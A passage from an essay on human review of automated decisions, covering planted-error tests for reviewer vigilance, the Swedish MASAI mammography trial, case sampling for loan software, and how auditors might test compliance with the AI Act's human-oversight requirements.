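Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as test them. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for hidden objects. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Someone who sees only correct decisions all morning stops expecting a wrong one. Wolfe's group later found that short sessions with many objects and immediate feedback kept people's performance up when they returned to images that rarely contained one. An office could similarly give reviewers half an hour of altered files each day, with immediate feedback.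 That feedback would also provide what the Joint Research Centre's interviewees said they lacked.

Selective referral has the best large-scale evidence, though it comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software sorted the mammograms of about 53,000 women by risk. One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second also read those with the highest risk, with marks from the software to help. In a control group of similar size, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the control group. The AI-supported group required 44 percent fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

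Lenders can't copy this directly, because people in the car-loan experiment were weakest on the riskiest loans, whereas a second look is most useful on the riskiest mammograms. A lender might do better to refer applications where the record is thin, two data sources disagree, or the applicant says something is wrong, since in these cases a person can find out something new.

The ten reviewers could pick 200 of the 10,000 cases at random and spend 21 minutes on each, rather than 25 seconds on every case. They would expect to find about ten wrong decisions, enough to estimate that the software errs in roughly 2 to 8 percent of cases, and they would have time to find out why. If four of the ten had the same cause, correcting the software could fix some 200 errors a day, more than the reviewers caught by reading everything. Sampling doesn't help the other 9,800 people in the meantime, so it can't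 replace a right to review.

### How to test for compliance

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor might check compliance with the AI Act's requirements. A checklist is cheap but easy to satisfy on paper. In an experiment, much like the Dutch authority's mystery shopping, researchers count the errors that overseers detect and correctly override. Experiments are expensive, require people who know how to run them, and may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change. The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

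An experiment of this kind should plant correct decisions as well as wrong ones. A test with only planted errors measures just *c*, and a reviewer who overturned everything would score perfectly. The auditor also needs *f*, which is harder to measure because it is small. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 2 percent of correct decisions would on average overturn 10 out of 500, but chance could easily make it 5 or 15, which fall on opposite sides of the 1.6 percent at which review stops being worthwhile. With 2,000 correct cases, the result would be much clearer. Reviewers should also work at their normal pace and not know which files are part of the test. Otherwise, it will measure how well they work when they know they are being watched.

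Then the auditor can put the two numbers into the inequality and compare the result with that of the software alone. She should do this separately for each group the law protects, because reviewers might reduce errors overall but increase those that affect women or foreigners, which was the danger in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Some errors have no agreed answer to test against. An auditor can test whether reviewers notice an extra zero added to an applicant's income, but unfairness is harder to test for. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so experts may disagree about whether a given refusal was unfair. The organisation could state beforehand which definition it uses and what its reviewers should do about it. Otherwise, Langer and colleagues warn, it can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.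 Small firms will find this testing expensive, and a regulator or trade association could help by preparing a common set of test files for a routine decision such as a consumer loan.
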